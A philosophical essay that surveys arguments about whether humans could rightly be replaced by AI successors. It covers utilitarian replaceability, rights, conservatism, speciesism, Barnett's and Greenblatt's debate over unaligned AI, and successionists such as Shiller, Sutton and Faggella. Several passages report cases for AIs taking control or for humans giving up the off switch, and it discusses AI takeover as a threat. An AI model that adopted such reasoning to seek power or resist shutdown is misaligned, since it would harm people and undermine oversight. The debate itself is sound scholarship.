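Replaceability is the claim that the loss of one being can be fully made good by creating another that is at least as well off. On this view, the loss of humans could be made good if whoever replaces us is at least as well off as we are. In *Practical Ethics*, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer describes the total utilitarian as treating sentient beings as receptacles for something valuable, so that "it does not matter if a receptacle gets broken" as long as its contents can be moved to another without spilling.

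Singer's discussion is about animals raised for meat. If a farmer painlessly kills a happy animal and raises another just as happy, a total utilitarian will find it hard to say what was wrong with that. In the 1993 edition, Singer was more willing to accept this for animals that live from moment to moment than for beings who know they have a future and want things from it. On that account, replacing most humans would be harder to justify than replacing hens. The same would be true of an AI with long-term plans, if it was a bearer of value at all.

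Regan objects to this whole view. He imagines a cup that holds sweet or bitter liquids. Only the liquids have value, and for a utilitarian, he says, you and I are like the cup. His example is his rich Aunt Bea, who is old, inactive and sour but not physically ill, and who prefers to go on living. If her nephew has her killed now, with a doctor's help, he can avoid a large tax bill and give a large sum to a children's hospital. If nobody finds out, and the joy of the children and their parents outweighs everything she loses, Regan thinks a utilitarian would have to call the killing a duty.

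He concludes that individuals have "inherent value", which doesn't depend on their happiness or their usefulness to others. All who have it have it equally, regardless of talent or occupation, and it gives them a right not to be treated as resources. A plan to kill humanity so that happier beings could use the galaxies would be Aunt Bea's case on a huge scale. It would be wrong even if every human were as miserable as she is and the successors were delightful.

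Much of Regan's case rests on the judgement that killing Aunt Bea is wrong and that utilitarians can't properly explain why. Utilitarians could reply that a society in which doctors and nephews made such calculations would soon be frightened and unhappy. That is a good reason to forbid the killing in practice, but most people would give a different reason on Aunt Bea's behalf.

Regan's view offers humans strong protection, but he developed it to defend animals, and it gives no grounds for excluding an AI that has a life of its own to lose. The view protects individuals who already exist, so no one's rights would be violated if humanity ended because everybody freely decided not to have children.

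### Why a person's good matters

David Velleman defends a related idea by asking why anyone's welfare matters. His essay *A Right of Self-Termination?* opens at a dinner during his first weeks of chemotherapy. A fellow philosopher, who was smoking, defended his right to decide whether to live and die as a smoker or to quit and "merely survive". Velleman, who would have been glad merely to survive, was outraged. The essay then questions whether people may end their lives because they would benefit from doing so.

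The argument starts from the idea that something can be good for a thing without mattering. *Velleman on Suicide*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of regular oil changes, which are good for Ayesha's car but matter only insofar as she has a use for the car. What is good for Ayesha, in turn, matters insofar as Ayesha herself matters. So we should care about a person's welfare because the person matters, and it makes no sense to care about someone's welfare while thinking that person worthless.

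Velleman infers that destroying a person for the sake of her own good is irrational. In an essay that Brewminate republished, he compares it to making oneself miserable to get money. If money is valuable only as a means to happiness, this gives up the end for the means. The comparison is less convincing for a dying patient in great pain. Those who help her die may do so because she matters to them. One can reject Velleman's conclusion about such cases and still accept his starting point.

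The starting point makes it harder to justify killing existing people to create happier ones. Nobody is waiting to be created, so the happiness of a possible successor doesn't yet matter for anyone's sake. Someone who says we ought to kill Ayesha because the universe would then contain more welfare is treating welfare as though it mattered apart from people. But once successors exist and are persons, they matter as she does. Velleman's argument against trading a person for her own benefits doesn't by itself show what to do when her interests conflict with theirs.

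Velleman also separates a person's worth from her opinion of it. Baker (2022), in lecture slides on the argument, quotes him as saying that people have no special authority over their own dignity, the value they have as rational beings, although they do have a say over what is in their interest. If that is right, people can't make themselves worthless by agreeing that they are. Even if the outcome of CEV were that humanity would, on reflection, consent to its own replacement, this wouldn't show that people had stopped mattering. Many liberals will find this hard to accept, because they think a person may give her life for something she cares about more.

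### Keeping what is already here

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) holds that the distinction between a valuable thing and the value it carries also applies to buildings, institutions and works of art. He defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when it could be replaced with something of greater value. If a town could demolish its medieval chapel and use the stone to build a slightly more beautiful one, someone who cares only about the quantity of beauty should approve, but Cohen thinks that this person has failed to value the chapel.

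He describes two ways of valuing a thing that don't depend on how much value it has or what type. In *particular* valuing, a person values a thing as the particular thing it is. In *personal* valuing, she values it because of its relation to her, as she might keep her grandmother's chipped teapot when better ones are on sale. He also suggests, more briefly, that we should accept some things as given. In the case for keeping humans, particular valuing can support keeping the individuals now alive, or the species if it is itself a valuable thing, while personal valuing supports loyalty to one's own kind.

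Cohen argues that something with intrinsic value is worth cherishing, and that nothing is worth cherishing unless we would have reason to regret its destruction as such. People who care only about the amount of value never have this reason, because an equally good replacement leaves them with nothing to regret. But regret doesn't always amount to a reason to refuse an exchange. A couple may regret selling the house in which their children grew up and still be right to sell it. Cohen doesn't say how much weight the conservative reason has. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him asking readers not to expect him to weigh it against other truths.

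Cohen's bias may also be unnecessary to explain his examples. Sass (2021) observes in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that a consequentialist can count historical significance as part of a thing's value. The new chapel would then be worth less than it appears, because it lacks the old one's eight hundred years of weddings and mourning. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) likewise finds that Cohen's own cases don't favour his thesis over standard theories of value, although it constructs another case, Mirrored Histories, that does favour his thesis for people who share his attitude. Humanity's history would similarly count against replacing us, but a sufficiently valuable successor could outweigh it.

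Other philosophers have tried to explain where the bias comes from. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, appeals to people's attachments to things in their lives. Severing these attachments is painful, which gives us a reason to favour a thing someone is attached to over one that nobody is. But if the pain were the only reason, it would give us little reason to oppose sudden extinction, since nobody would be left to feel the loss.

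Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, gives an account that applies better to people than to chapels. He sees problems with explaining the bias by the mere existence of valuable things, or by the attitudes of those who value them. His own version protects things that events can be good or bad for. Destroying a happy person is bad for her, but failing to create one is bad for nobody. Existing people therefore have a claim that possible successors lack, which is what a defender of existing people needs. The account gives less support to preserving the species, unless something can be bad for a species without being bad for any of its members.

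### Whether separate concern prevents replacement

Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, argues that utilitarians can avoid treating people as containers for value. If Bob is in agony, a "utility fundamentalist" wants to relieve his pain because there should be less pain in the universe, and helping Bob is a side effect. A "welfarist" wants to relieve the pain because it is bad for Bob. Chappell agrees that the first attitude is perverse but sees no reason why a utilitarian should have it.

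A welfarist might still treat people as interchangeable. Chappell imagines Connie the Consequentialist, who has enough antidote for only one of two poison victims. Because total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. He thinks she is making a deep moral mistake, because her only basic desire is for as much welfare as possible, and each victim is merely part of what would satisfy it.

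A better utilitarian would have a separate desire for each person's good. She would still think the victims equally important and might flip a coin to decide, but she would be torn, because whichever she chose, she would be failing someone she wanted to save. Chappell calls this *token-pluralistic* utilitarianism because it treats each individual's welfare as a distinct good. One person's larger gain can outweigh another's loss but doesn't cancel it. Someone who harms Bob to help Sally more therefore has something to regret for Bob's sake, unlike someone who spends $5 to earn $10.

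The philosopher Seth Lazar considers Connie's attitude a straw man. Total welfare is just everyone's welfare taken together, so he doubts that anyone could value the total for its own sake and its parts only as means. Chappell (2018) argues in response, in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, that parts can be means to a whole. For example, someone who wants to be rich cares about each dollar as a part of her wealth but has no attachment to any particular one. A person could care about people in the same way, even if few utilitarians do.

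Chappell's view describes utilitarian sacrifice much more humanely, but it is less clear that it prevents any such sacrifice. His main argument against replacing one person with another comes from the paper's separate discussion of death. Most of us would not want someone to die in the prime of life and be replaced by a slightly happier person. Chappell suggests that death is bad partly because it thwarts a person's plans and projects, and that this harm could outweigh the replacement's slightly greater happiness.

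We can test this with some invented numbers. Suppose that *n* people now exist, that each would have welfare *w* over the rest of her life, and that each death has an extra cost *d* because of the plans it destroys. The alternative is *m* successors with welfare *s* each. If the two groups can't coexist, a utilitarian who accepts Chappell's account of death should favour replacement when

m × s > n × (w + d).

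Suppose there are 8 billion people, and *w* and *d* are both 50. The right-hand side is then 800 billion. Replacing each person with one successor whose welfare is 55 gives only 440 billion, so the ranking favours keeping people alive. But 20 billion successors with a welfare of 50 each give 1 trillion, which is more than the right-hand side. Even if *d* were a hundred times larger, a civilization that filled enough planets would still exceed the new total.

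Separate concern for each person doesn't change this result, because it affects how the utilitarian regards the loss but not the weights. She would still replace all 8 billion people, though she would mourn each of them. Chappell (2009), in *Equal vs Identical Value*, seems to accept the general point, since he agrees with a commenter that people may be replaceable without being mere receptacles. In the same discussion he says he regards chickens as mere instruments to the total welfare of animals, and a successor that regarded humans the same way would have nothing to mourn when it replaced them.

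*Value Receptacles* leaves open, in a footnote, whether we should prefer benefiting actual people to creating new, happier ones. Chappell doesn't think that respect for separate persons requires this preference, but he allows that it may be plausible on other grounds and that utilitarians could then revise their theory of value. Someone who wants to rule out replacement, not just regret it, needs either such a revision or a right like the one Regan gives Aunt Bea. If the revision only gives extra weight to existing people, enough successors could still outweigh them. A right would hold regardless of the number of successors, unless it had exceptions for very high stakes.

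### The species as something worth keeping

These arguments mainly concern people who would lose their lives. They have little bearing on a future in which everybody lives to a comfortable old age and nobody has children. In *On the Survival of Humanity*, the philosopher Johann Frick argues that even then we would have a reason to keep humanity going. He thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake because of capacities such as language, sensitivity to moral reasons, and the ability to make art and science. In his view, responding properly to this value includes wanting humanity to survive.

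This reason differs from the total utilitarian's. People who value the Welsh language want there to be Welsh speakers in a hundred years, but they don't have to want as many as possible. Similarly, someone can want humanity to last without thinking that ten billion people are better than one billion, or that couples wrong the children they decide not to have.

It is harder to say what counts as the survival of humanity. *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper on the meaning and value of humanity, recounts a scenario from the end of Frick's article. Humans continue to exist, but in separate generations that know nothing of one another, so each has to start from scratch. The species survives biologically, but no one finishes a cathedral her grandparents began or corrects a theory she learned at school. If this seems to leave out much of what we hoped would survive, then by "humanity" we mean more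 than a series of human bodies. *‘Humanity’* observes that most people, when pressed, don't think humanity is simply all living humans either, but treat it almost as a corporate body that exists apart from its members.

The scenario creates a problem for species preservationists. If DNA is what counts, it is hard to see why its survival should be so important. If memory, culture and the capacities on Frick's list are what count, an artificial civilization that knew our history and continued our sciences might preserve more of humanity than a generation of people who had forgotten everything. Cohen's particular valuing offers preservationists a reply. Humanity may be worth keeping as one historical thing, with its animal bodies, languages and long memory, just as a chapel may be worth keeping even though an architect could reproduce all its best features elsewhere.

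This also answers part of the complaint in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that species preservationism rules out, in principle, an AI civilization being as valuable as ours. A person who wants Welsh to survive doesn't have to think that Italian is an inferior language. Similarly, a species preservationist can admit that an AI successor would be equally valuable and still object to losing humanity. But she can't easily justify asking billions of existing people to give up decades of life for a slightly better chance that humanity survives. The value of the species is plausible as a reason to have children, teach them history and avoid wiping ourselves out, but much less plausible as a reason that outranks everyone's welfare.

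### Loyalty to one's own kind

On a more partial view, we may put humans first because we are human, without any claim about how valuable humanity is. The standard objection is that this is speciesism, which gives some beings more weight simply because of their species, much as racists favour their own race. An AI that feels and plans as we do would seem to have the same claim on us as a human with the same capacities.

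Bernard Williams answers this charge in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He thinks the critics assume that anyone who favours humans must believe humans are especially important to the universe. Williams thinks nothing is important to the universe, since it has no point of view. Things are important to someone, and humans are important to us. Humans aren't important to the universe, but that is no more a reason to stop caring about them than it is to stop caring about our children.

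Williams also denies that the comparison with racism is accurate. Racists seldom say merely that someone is white. They usually claim that other races are less intelligent or less honest, which is false but might be relevant if it were true. But when a passer-by pulls a stranger from a river, "it's a human being" seems to be a complete reason, without any further claim about human abilities.

Williams then imagines that benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens arrive on Earth, study us, and conclude that the universe would be better without us. Some humans might find the aliens' reasoning sound and offer to help. Williams thinks it would be appropriate to ask those humans whose side they are on. The case is quite similar to replacement by AI, because the successors are assumed to be wise and good, and most readers still want to resist them.

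But people can ask the same question on behalf of almost any group. A white mob could ask it of a white lawyer who defended a black client. If loyalty to humans is acceptable and loyalty to a race isn't, we need more than loyalty to explain the difference. In Williams's example, part of the explanation may be that the aliens intend to get rid of us. A person can resist that as a victim, without any special attachment to the species.

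Some opponents of replacement by AI appeal to kinship. They concede that it would be arbitrary to define value in a way that required biological humans, and say they oppose replacement because they prefer their own kind. They see humanity as something like a very large family. A mother wouldn't let anyone kill or sterilise her children so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she doesn't need to believe her children are the best available to refuse.

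Defenders of the appeal to kinship can accept gradual change in humans as long as each generation comes from the one before and endorses the next, as when our ape ancestors slowly became human. They contrast this with an imagined case in which apes raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally admirable, peacefully sterilise the apes, and inherit the planet. Even if both processes produce equally good minds, the apes' line ends in the second. Each generation in the first process also matters for its own sake, not merely as a step towards better descendants.

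Critics reply that an instinct doesn't justify itself. Humans may also have an inborn urge to hurt their rivals, and decent people try to control it. Critics add that love doesn't always follow descent, since people love adopted children and may come to love artificial ones. Both points are correct, but neither defeats the preference. Most people who reflect on their love for their families approve of it, but they don't approve of their urge for revenge. And the possibility of loving a newcomer is a reason to make room for it, but doesn't justify giving up those one already loves.

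Partiality of this kind gives different people different reasons. I have a reason to save my daughter that you don't have, and an AI might have a similar reason to save other AIs. Partiality therefore gives an impartial judge no reason to favour humans. That is a limitation if we want to persuade the AI, but people deciding whether to build their own replacements aren't impartial judges. Partiality also has limits. A father may buy medicine for his own child before anyone else's, but that doesn't entitle him to burn down the neighbours' house to give his child a better view. Similarly, partiality can support a refusal to make way for AIs without excusing cruelty towards them.

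### Norms against killing and taking

Existing people may not need a special claim to value in order to be protected. In *Being Nicer Than Clippy*, Carlsmith separates two fears that people often combine: that AIs will kill everyone, steal what people own and overthrow their governments, and that AIs with different values will gain enough power to decide what happens to the galaxies. Both can be described as problems of wrong values, since an AI with perfect values would presumably do neither. But we already have strong norms against killing and stealing, and they apply whatever the offender's values are.

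Carlsmith points out that a total utilitarian with enough power would pose the same problem as a paperclip-maximizing AI. The matter in human bodies could produce more pleasure in some other form, so pure total utilitarianism would recommend converting them. The same would apply to someone who wanted only to fill the universe with love and beauty, because existing people are unlikely to be the best possible arrangement of their atoms. A good ranking of outcomes therefore doesn't guarantee anyone's safety. Being nice includes giving other people's wishes some weight in themselves, even when we would prefer a world arranged differently.

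Carlsmith isolates the second fear by imagining a group of humans who love paperclips. They are kind, cooperative and law-abiding, and they spend their own money on paperclips, which they keep in their backyards. A liberal society would treat this like stamp collecting. He then supposes that they are also more productive and better coordinated than everyone else, and that they gradually acquire most of the world's wealth and influence through honest trade that makes others richer. Nobody loses life or property, and everyone else has a secure and very large backyard in which to pursue other things, but most of the future's resources become paperclips.

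Carlsmith considers this a catastrophic waste, but very different from an invasion. The people in the backyards are competing with the paperclip lovers for resources that neither group owns, such as distant galaxies, and competition doesn't justify the violence that self-defence might. They have mainly lost influence as specifiers; they have lost very little as bearers of value, and might be better off than anyone alive today.

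These norms protect people without requiring them to be happier, more numerous or more interesting than whatever would replace them. A burglar who would get more pleasure from a painting than its owner does still may not take it. The norms therefore protect people more reliably than adding up welfare would, but they cover less. They would not keep the species going if people stopped having children, and they don't settle who owns what. Carlsmith admits that property, taxation and the claims of wild animals to their territory raise difficult questions. The norms also work only if others respect them or can be forced to comply, and an AI that could kill everyone might not respect them and might be too powerful to force.

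They also have exceptions. Nobody may torture a child in his own living room, and Carlsmith would extend this to digital minds on a home computer. He also argues that AIs that matter morally and already live among us should have a share in shaping the future, even if their values differ from ours. He suspects that Yudkowsky's reasons for having CEV consult all of humanity instead of just the programmers, such as fairness and not being a jerk, apply to these AIs too. He is also open to tolerating sophisticated agents that may not be conscious. A peaceful AI that wanted to make paperclips in its own backyard would therefore have some of the same protection as its human neighbours, and their dislike of paperclips would not be enough to justify seizing its wire.

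## Neither role reserved for humans

Norms against stealing would protect a peaceful AI's wire even if the AI's own life had no value. On an impartial view, which goes further, any being with welfare is a bearer of value, whatever its body or origin, and human minds have no special authority over what is good.

The claim that bearers of value need not be human starts from ordinary cases, such as a dog with a broken leg. The injury is bad for the dog because of how it feels to the dog. The dog's species matters only because it affects what the dog can feel, so if an AI could feel the same thing, its pain would be just as bad. Anyone who wants to count the AI's pain for less has to explain why being made of silicon makes a difference.

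The claim about specifiers is more radical. Natural selection produced human values, and it would be a strange coincidence if the tastes of one species included everything worth having. One can accept the claim about bearers and reject this one. Yudkowsky, for example, would welcome very strange minds, but he thinks we have only the human standard for judging which ones to welcome.

### Why alignment could be neutral for total welfare

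In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett asks what a total utilitarian should think of AIs that don't share human preferences. Total utilitarians count either conscious experience or satisfied preferences. Aligning an AI changes its preferences but doesn't obviously change whether they are satisfied. If one AI wants gardens, another wants paperclips, and both get what they want, a preference utilitarian has no reason to favour the first. Alignment would therefore make little difference to total welfare unless aligned AIs were more likely to be conscious or to create other conscious beings.

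Barnett doubts that aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious than unaligned ones. He thinks people who disagree usually have the paperclip maximizer in mind and assume that a mind with such a pointless goal can't be conscious. But a civilization of paperclip makers might enjoy its work. Utilitarians count a man's satisfaction when he gets the luxury wristwatch he longed for, even though his goal is no nobler than making paperclips.

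He also suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sophisticated minds. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If octopuses are conscious, consciousness has evolved at least twice. Most theories of consciousness also explain it by how a mind processes information, and machines could process information that way too.

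The octopus is weaker evidence than it seems, because octopuses and humans both have nervous systems that evolved to find food and avoid injury, and an AI might have nothing similar. But this doubt applies to aligned AIs too. Barnett's argument can therefore hold even if it is quite uncertain whether machines are conscious, provided that alignment doesn't change how likely an AI is to be conscious.

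Barnett finds the other possibility more plausible. Some humans want more happy beings to exist, so AIs that shared human preferences might create them. But few people are total utilitarians, and apart from wanting children, most show little desire to add conscious beings to the universe. Barnett says that when humans do create conscious beings, it is most commonly for some other purpose, such as food.

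Some human preferences can even limit total welfare. Most people want to leave wild habitats alone, but a total utilitarian might prefer to cover them with data centres that run immense numbers of happy AIs. A strict total utilitarian might also favour forcing people to have children. Barnett says no country has proposed this as an answer to falling birth rates. AIs that cared less about nature or reproductive freedom could produce more welfare than AIs that respected human wishes.

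Barnett expects that people with aligned AI would spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. These preferences are *indexical*, meaning that they refer to whoever holds them. Each person wants comfort for herself, not for whoever can enjoy it most. Whether the AIs supplying this comfort were conscious would depend mainly on whether conscious workers were cheaper to run. AIs working for other AIs would face much the same economic pressures.

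In the discussion that followed, Barnett added that alignment might make a small human population very rich, while unaligned AIs might be poorer but far more numerous. With invented figures, 10 billion people with a welfare of 100 each would have a total welfare of 1 trillion, while 1 trillion AIs with a welfare of 5 each would have 5 trillion.

He concludes that alignment could be good or bad for total welfare and that we have no strong reason to expect either. He still supports alignment work for the sake of people alive today.

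### Value that somebody creates on purpose

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that Barnett had focused mostly on the wrong source of value. He expects nearly all of the future's value, by utilitarian standards, to come from people or AIs who deliberately try to create good lives. Welfare that arises as a by-product of making goods would hardly matter, because a computation designed to contain as much value as possible can contain far more than one designed to run a factory.

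Suppose, for illustration, that a unit of computing power produces 1 unit of welfare when its owner uses it for ordinary purposes and 1,000 when its owner uses it to create good lives. If humans own 100 units and devote 10 to good lives, they produce 10,090 units of welfare, only 90 of them as by-products of ordinary use. AIs that own the same 100 units and devote 1 to good lives produce 1,099, but if they devote 20, they produce 20,080. The argument therefore doesn't automatically favour humans, and the question becomes who will care about creating good lives, and how much, rather than who is conscious at work.

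Greenblatt thinks altruists could have more influence than their numbers alone would give them. He imagines that 10% of people, weighted by wealth, want to use vast amounts of computation for good, while the rest compete for status. The status seekers might bid up the price of land on Earth or of the best-looking stars but take little interest in computation, so the altruists could buy it cheaply. He also expects humans who reflect carefully to move towards views like his own, with less agreement from AIs.

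Barnett objected to treating selfish consumption as negligible, arguing that if an AI gives itself an intensely happy experience, a utilitarian should value that as much as the same experience given as a gift. Greenblatt replied that selfish beings have little reason to create more beings, and that about ten billion humans enjoying themselves would be a very inefficient way to fill the universe with welfare, however happy they were. He also thinks current training will likely produce AIs that want certain outcomes in the world and don't particularly want pleasant experiences of their own.

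Another commenter supported Greenblatt with a small model. It has a million possible value systems, all built from human moral concepts. We know that some humans are utilitarians but not whether any of the AIs would be, so in the model humans hold 1,000 of these systems in equal shares, including utilitarianism, and the AIs hold 1,000 chosen at random. Under human control, utilitarians get 1/1,000 of the resources. Under AI control, utilitarianism has a 1/1,000 chance of being represented and would then get a 1/1,000 share, so its expected share is one in a million.

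The gap comes entirely from the random choice. If the AIs instead pick up 500 of the 1,000 value systems that humans hold, they have a 1/2 chance of including utilitarianism, which gets a 1/500 share if included, so its expected share is again 1/1,000. Barnett expects AIs to learn moral concepts from human data, though he admits that an AI can understand a concept without caring about it. The dispute over neutrality is thus largely an empirical question about what training produces.

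Greenblatt said his points don't make a clear case that unaligned AI would be worse. But they show that Barnett can't establish neutrality just by observing that most humans aren't utilitarians, because a small minority could matter enormously if it were the only group trying to create good lives on a large scale.

### Worthy successors

Greenblatt also said that if he shared Barnett's expectations, he would be very excited about a campaign to hand most resources to a carefully built AI successor with moral views that people found broadly reasonable. If neither ordinary humans nor accidental AIs will do much to create good lives, a successor designed to do so should do far better than both.

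The philosopher Derek Shiller defended a similar conclusion in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues that we have strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we would sacrifice comparatively little. If we could design artificial creatures with better lives than ours, he thinks we should bring about our own extinction so that the planet's resources could go to them. The sacrifice might be fairly small if people stopped having children, but it would be enormous if existing people were killed. His argument also depends on the artificial creatures being better off than we are, whereas Barnett claims only that they might do about as well.

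Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work in AI, has made the best-known public case for letting AIs take over. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes an essay in which he asks why AIs that became smarter than people shouldn't also become more powerful. He compares them to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. When the essayist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton began his answer by saying he sees nothing sacred about human DNA.

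*Matthew Barnett's shortform* uses the same comparison to support a more modest proposal, which is to give unaligned AIs legal standing and some control over the future, just as we give some control to children who don't share all our values. The comparison works better for this proposal than for Sutton's. Parents have laws and courts, even though they have no off switch for their children, and no single child is powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Rejecting the sanctity of human DNA also doesn't make it acceptable to kill people.

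The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella has organised events around the idea of a "worthy successor". He defines this, in a 2025 report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, as an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly have it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life. About a hundred people attended his gathering, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025). Under this definition, humans still have one important role as specifiers, because a successor is worthy only if we would gladly choose it.

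The journalist Sigal Samuel attended a later symposium in New York for Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). There, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch carrying it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and create bliss and kinds of value that we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

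People who welcome a successor have very different reasons. Faggella's torch argument is impartial and concerns experience and moral value. A researcher from a major AI company told Vox that he was content for humans to die out because AIs had learned from human text, so the human spirit would live on in them. He apparently values AIs as our heirs, which still gives humans a special place. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement, has faith in the universe's tendency towards more intelligent systems. That isn't an argument about welfare, since the universe could become more intelligent without containing anyone who enjoyed it.

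A commenter on *Alignment and succession* rejects maximizing any one quantity, such as intelligence or complexity, but doesn't think successionism requires it. People might one day judge particular AIs to be compassionate, intelligent and poetic, and want the future to belong to beings like them. Humans would then be choosing their successors by their own judgement rather than by a formula.

The philosopher Torres (2026) points out in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people in Silicon Valley want posthumans to take over but reject AI successionism, because they want to become those posthumans themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. This preference is no more impartial than wanting ordinary humans to continue, because from an impartial point of view an uploaded human has no better claim to the future than an AI that was never human.

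*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests why such views might spread. People who build AI while fearing what it could do are under psychological strain, and believing that they are heroes and that the future will be good whatever happens helps relieve it. This may well explain why some of them find succession attractive, but it doesn't show whether they are wrong.

A more serious objection is that an impartial AI might treat us as we treat squirrels, if minds could exceed ours as much as ours exceed a squirrel's. Engineers planning a dam don't add up the losses to every squirrel in the valley. One could reply that all beings above a certain level count equally. But an AI might then fill the universe with beings just above that level, and it would be unclear how to count minds that can merge and split. Someone who thinks equal pain or pleasure counts equally, whoever feels it, can reject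 the ranking of minds, but must still accept that beings with greater numbers or stronger feelings could outweigh us.

### Whose lights?

Samuel objects in her Vox report that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". Barnett and his critics had much the same argument in 2025, after he claimed that the usual long-term case for delaying AI depends on favouring the human species. One critic replied that AIs probably won't care about what humans care about, so a universe under their control will be worse "by our lights", which are the only guide we have to our values.

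Barnett asked whose values were meant. His own differ from those of most people, and the values of people now alive differ from those of humanity across all generations. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the argument and checking whether it still sounded fair. The test shows that a group's name adds nothing to an argument, but the critics were also worried about how large the difference in values would be. A North American might expect to be quite happy with a future shaped by Australians and still expect to find nothing he valued in one shaped by AIs.

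Some critics suspected that Barnett was relying on moral realism. If things are valuable only to someone, they couldn't see what an impartial standpoint would be, or why it would include AIs but not rocks. Barnett answered that he isn't a realist either, and that he counts beings that are sentient or have preferences, which excludes rocks. One critic thought this criterion was just as arbitrary as species membership, only slightly more inclusive. Barnett agreed that utilitarianism is arbitrary from a sufficiently neutral point of view, but said that it is a standard view and gives no weight to species membership.

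Barnett and his critics disagree less about metaethics than the critics first thought. Everyone who judges a future has to use some standard, and Barnett uses his own. But this is true whether the standard is broad or narrow, so it gives no reason to prefer a narrow one. A utilitarian would judge a galaxy of contented machines to be good by her own standard. Barnett and his critics still have to settle whether the contentment of a machine with strange goals counts, which is a question about bearers of value.

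Some of the disagreement concerns metaethics, because it depends on what "our" means. Yudkowsky thinks that humans mostly apply the same standard when they call something good, so one side could be mistaken. One critic held that each person ultimately cares about their own values, and that "human values" is a convenient term for what the people in the conversation have in common. If that is right, Barnett and his critics want different things, and he isn't making a mistake by valuing contented machines.

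### Letting only humans be a source of values

Critics make a related complaint that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is unfair to animals, aliens and AIs. Under CEV, the AI works only from humanity's extrapolated wishes, so other beings count only to the extent that humans turn out to care about them. The critics imagine a society of thinking, feeling beings in which only a quarter are human, and say it would clearly be wrong for the AI in charge to treat the other three quarters as a secondary concern.

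Defenders reply that people who care about animals will still care about them after extrapolation, so animals can be protected without a vote. The critics accept that this could work, but they aren't sure that even an idealised humanity would care much about, say, shrimp. They also doubt that we can safely postpone the question of who gets a vote, because an AI that answers only to human wishes will give others a vote only if humans want it to.

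Giving every animal a vote would cause problems of its own. One defender asks whether it would be better for the AI to draw half its values from spiders, which seem to want a world full of prey wrapped in silk and dissolved from the inside by acid. Spiders may be bearers of value and still be terrible specifiers. In the most careful version of the complaint, therefore, only beings who think and live together somewhat as humans do would get votes. One critic's rough test is whether they would fit into Star Trek's Federation.

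Yudkowsky has also defended the restriction on practical grounds. Other mammals aren't supporting the project, and they won't start a fight over who rules the world if we leave them out. One vote for each living human is a *Schelling point*, an option people can settle on without much negotiation because it stands out. If vegans asked for votes for animals and others wanted votes for trees, dead ancestors or God, people might never agree.

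This argument explains why people might settle on humanity as the group that gets votes, but it doesn't show that the result is just. Most humans have no more power over AI companies than chimpanzees do. One critic argues that if votes depend on bargaining power, heads of state and the staff of AI companies will probably get far more than an equal share. It is also hard to see why a fair allocation would give no votes to an AI that reasons and feels as we do.

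Yudkowsky recognises that a common defence of extrapolating only humans would also justify the programmers in extrapolating only themselves. The defence is that an animal lover need not worry, because her own extrapolated wishes will protect animals. The programmers could likewise say that their wishes will protect everyone else. Few people outside the company would find this reassuring, which is a good reason for an AI with humanlike capacities to reject the reasoning too.

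### Aliens who inherit nothing from us

Yudkowsky's science-fiction story *Three Worlds Collide* seems to conflict with his claim that a future without a detailed inheritance from human morals would contain "almost nothing of worth". Humans in the story meet two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own conscious children, and the Superhappies have abolished pain and want other species to do the same. Neither species inherited anything from human morals, but the human characters are horrified by what happens to the Babyeater children, and they wouldn't be if the children hardly mattered.

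A defender of Yudkowsky replied that the story isn't evidence about real aliens, because it is fiction and its aliens stand for differences among humans. The reader who had raised the objection agreed and restated it without the story. He argued that evolution elsewhere would probably produce animals that feel something like pleasure and pain. He values an octopus's life much less than a human's, but much more than a tiny paperclip. Anyone who disagrees, he argued, has to say at what point value disappears as we trace our ancestors back through *Homo erectus* and beyond. He concluded that if evolved animals have value, some kinds of AI might too.

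Another commenter separated the question of whether we should care about the welfare of other intelligent beings from the question of whether they would share our values. This is the distinction between bearers and specifiers applied to aliens, and it removes the strict contradiction in the story. The human characters judge by a human standard, and by that standard the Babyeater children matter, so the children can be bearers of value even though their species would be a dreadful source of values.

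The objection still weakens Yudkowsky's claim. If alien lives can be good by human standards, a future that aliens shape for their own reasons might contain many good lives, even if the aliens inherit nothing from us. To defend "almost nothing of worth", he needs to show that such lives would be very rare or add very little value.

One participant did defend the claim in full. If humans died out and octopuses later developed a civilization with art, music and science, he thinks this would be great for the octopuses but would have no value, because no humans would be there to value it. His opponent says he would pay something to turn on a switch that made the octopus civilization arise after humanity was gone. Many people would probably do the same, and their choice would be coherent, since a human standard can still apply to a future without humans.

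### What satisfied aliens are worth

How far Yudkowsky's claim holds depends partly on what welfare is. If hedonists are right, an alien's goals matter only through their effect on experience. A trillion conscious beings who delight in paperclips would have good lives, and a future full of them would be very valuable. Yudkowsky's claim would then hold only if unaligned AIs usually felt nothing, or suffered about as much as they enjoyed themselves.

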